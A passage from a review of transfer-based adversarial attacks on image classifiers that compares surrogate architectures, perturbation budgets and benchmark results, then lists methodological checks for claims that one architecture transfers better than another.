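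Even with the same 18 targets, the best surrogate depends on the attack. With PGD, examples made on VGG-16 fooled an average of 5.5 of the 18 networks, more than those from any other surrogate. With input diversity, VGG-16's average rose to 6.6 but ranked fifth, behind DeiT-B (9.5), ViT-B/16 (9.4), DenseNet-121 (7.8) and ResNet-50 (7.0). These counts include the surrogate itself.

The scoring method also affects the rankings. Yu and colleagues also combined the outputs of all 18 networks into a single prediction. With PGD, ViT-B/16 was the best surrogate on this measure. Its adversarial examples fooled the combined model 7.2% of the time, compared with 4.7% for those made on VGG-16.

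Their strictest measure counts an example only if it fools all 18 networks. The highest rate was 5.6%, which they see as further evidence that earlier work overestimated transfer. But this measure tends to fall as a benchmark adds targets, even if the average transfer rate stays the same. An example with an independent 80% chance of fooling each network would fool all 18 less than 2% of the time. The separate rates for CNNs and transformers are better evidence of overestimation.

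Some differences between target types may come from image resizing rather than architecture. The dynamic networks contain a ResNet-50 or a DenseNet-121, yet PGD examples made on ResNet-50 fooled them on only 7% to 10% of images, compared with 49% for an ordinary DenseNet-121. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks first process a shrunken copy of the image, whose scale differs from that of the perturbation. Most attacks worked better when the networks went on to examine patches at full resolution.

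The high rates on spiking networks could also be inflated. The test images had to be ones that all seven surrogates classified correctly before the attack, but this requirement did not apply to the other 11 targets, which include all the spiking networks. Errors that those targets would make without any attack may therefore count as successful attacks.

Yu and colleagues found little correlation between transfer and the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which appears to contradict the results on commercial services. This may be because their attacks all made changes of roughly similar length on any one surrogate, so even a strong effect of size would have been hard to see. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, compared attacks that make very small changes with attacks that use the whole budget.

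### Large budgets and damage to the image

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) warns that untargeted attacks with the usual budget of 16 may succeed through general damage to the image. It therefore recommends a budget of 4 as the main test and targeted attacks as a second test, because general damage is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label.

The table shows its results for OPS, an attack that combines image transformations with random perturbations. The surrogate is an ordinary ResNet-50, and all the networks classified the 500 test images correctly before the attack.

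| Target | Untargeted, budget 16 | Untargeted, budget 4 | Targeted, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.4% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Swin-B | 67.2% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| ViT-B | 65.0% | 8.2% | 10.6% |

The targets differ much less at the larger budget. OPS fools ConvNeXt-B about 1.3 times as often as ViT-B at a budget of 16, and 2.7 times as often at a budget of 4. With a targeted attack, ViT-B is easier to fool than Swin-B.

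It is less clear that image damage explains the high rates at 16. Plain PGD with the same budget fooled these three targets on only 6.2% of images, compared with 71.9% for OPS, so the large budget alone does not explain them. OPS might still change the image more within that budget or hide more of the object, but general damage could hardly produce its average targeted success of 11.7%.

Genuine transfer would also fall sharply at the smaller budget, since first-order theory predicts that attacks need a large budget when gradients are weakly aligned. Comparing each adversarial example with random noise of the same size would separate the two explanations, because random noise should cause only general damage.

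In the paper's tests, a shared architecture also did little to help transfer when only one of the networks was robustly trained. With a budget of 4, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and examples made on the robust network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. None of the six other attacks exceeded 2.2% from the ordinary network to the robust one, or 6.4% in reverse.

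PGD attacks transferred between adversarially trained networks of different architectures had an average success rate of 5.8%, about the same as attacks transferred from the robust ResNet-50 to the ordinary one. But robust targets are much harder to fool. As a percentage of the success rate of a direct attack on the same target, transfer success was about 18% between the robust networks, 5.6% from the robust ResNet-50 to the ordinary one, and 1.2% from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the robust one.

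These results show that a difference in training can outweigh a shared architecture. They do not rule out an effect of architecture when the training matches, because the comparison includes no two robust networks with the same architecture. Examples from the robust Swin-B fooled the robust ViT-B on 13.6% of images, compared with 7.4% and 8.4% for examples from the two robust CNNs, which hints that examples transfer better between transformers.

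### Comparing surrogates in a large benchmark

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests attacks under a common set-up: ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate, 1,000 images resized to 224×224, a perturbation budget of 16, and 10 steps for untargeted attacks. The targets are eight ordinary networks, including ResNet-50 itself, and five defended ones. Most attacks outside the gradient-based category build on the momentum attack, which allows a fair comparison of what each one adds. On this benchmark, several newer gradient-based attacks transfer less well than variance tuning, an older method that their developers could have used as a baseline.

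The benchmark is less useful for comparing surrogates because it uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate for some attacks and a ViT for others, and each attack relies on features of its surrogate's design. The table averages the published rates for three of these attacks on targets other than the two surrogates.

| Surrogate and attack | VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 | PiT, Visformer and Swin |
|---|---|---|
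| ResNet-50, Skip Gradient Method | 64.9% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50, BPA | 92.1% | 63.5% |
| ViT, token gradient regularization | 72.6% | 68.5% |

The ViT looks like a better surrogate against CNNs when compared with the Skip Gradient Method but a worse one when compared with BPA, and neither comparison isolates the effect of architecture.

Because the benchmark counts ordinary mistakes as successes, an adversarially trained network appears slightly easier to fool with I-FGSM than VGG-16 (39.7% against 36.5%). Adding momentum to the attack raised VGG-16's rate to 57.9% but the adversarially trained network's only to 40.6%. This small increase suggests that most of the adversarially trained network's errors were ordinary mistakes.

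The gap between architecture families almost disappears in this benchmark when the attack is strong enough. Under the momentum attack, adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fooled the three other CNNs on an average of 49.6% of images and the four networks with attention on 22.8%. Under OPS, the rates were 98.7% and 94.8%, so close to 100% that they are a poor measure of how the architectures differ.

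The OPS results also differ between studies. Wang and colleagues report a rate of 90.6% from ResNet-50 to a ViT, while *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports 65.0%, also with a budget of 16. The ViT's ordinary errors cannot explain this gap, because it would have to misclassify 73% of clean images to raise a true transfer rate of 65.0% to an apparent 90.6%. The two studies may have used different network weights, and one used attack steps of a tenth of the budget while the other used a quarter. Comparing surrogates across the two papers could therefore produce a difference of 25 points without any change in architecture.

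### Checks for a claim about architecture

A claim that one architecture transfers better than another is more convincing if the test meets these conditions:

- The surrogates have similar clean accuracy, the same pre-training data and similar training recipes. If the networks are downloads, the paper names the exact weights.
- Every target classifies the test images correctly before the attack. If not, the paper gives each target's clean error so that readers can correct the rates.
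- There is a random-noise control of equal size on the same images. One way to make it is to take the finished perturbation and flip its sign at randomly chosen pixels, which keeps the size of each change but removes the direction that the surrogate supplied.
- The ranking holds at more than one budget and for more than one attack, including one that limits overfitting to the surrogate. At least some of the rates should be far enough from 0% and 100% to reveal a difference.
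- The targets come from several architecture families, and the paper reports each family separately. The averages leave out attacks on the surrogate itself.
- The paper states every network's input size and how the researchers resized, cropped or padded the adversarial images. Ideally, all the networks take images of the same size.
- The researchers trained each architecture several times from different random weights, and the difference between architectures is larger than the variation between runs. Testing more images or attacks on a single trained copy cannot replace this check.
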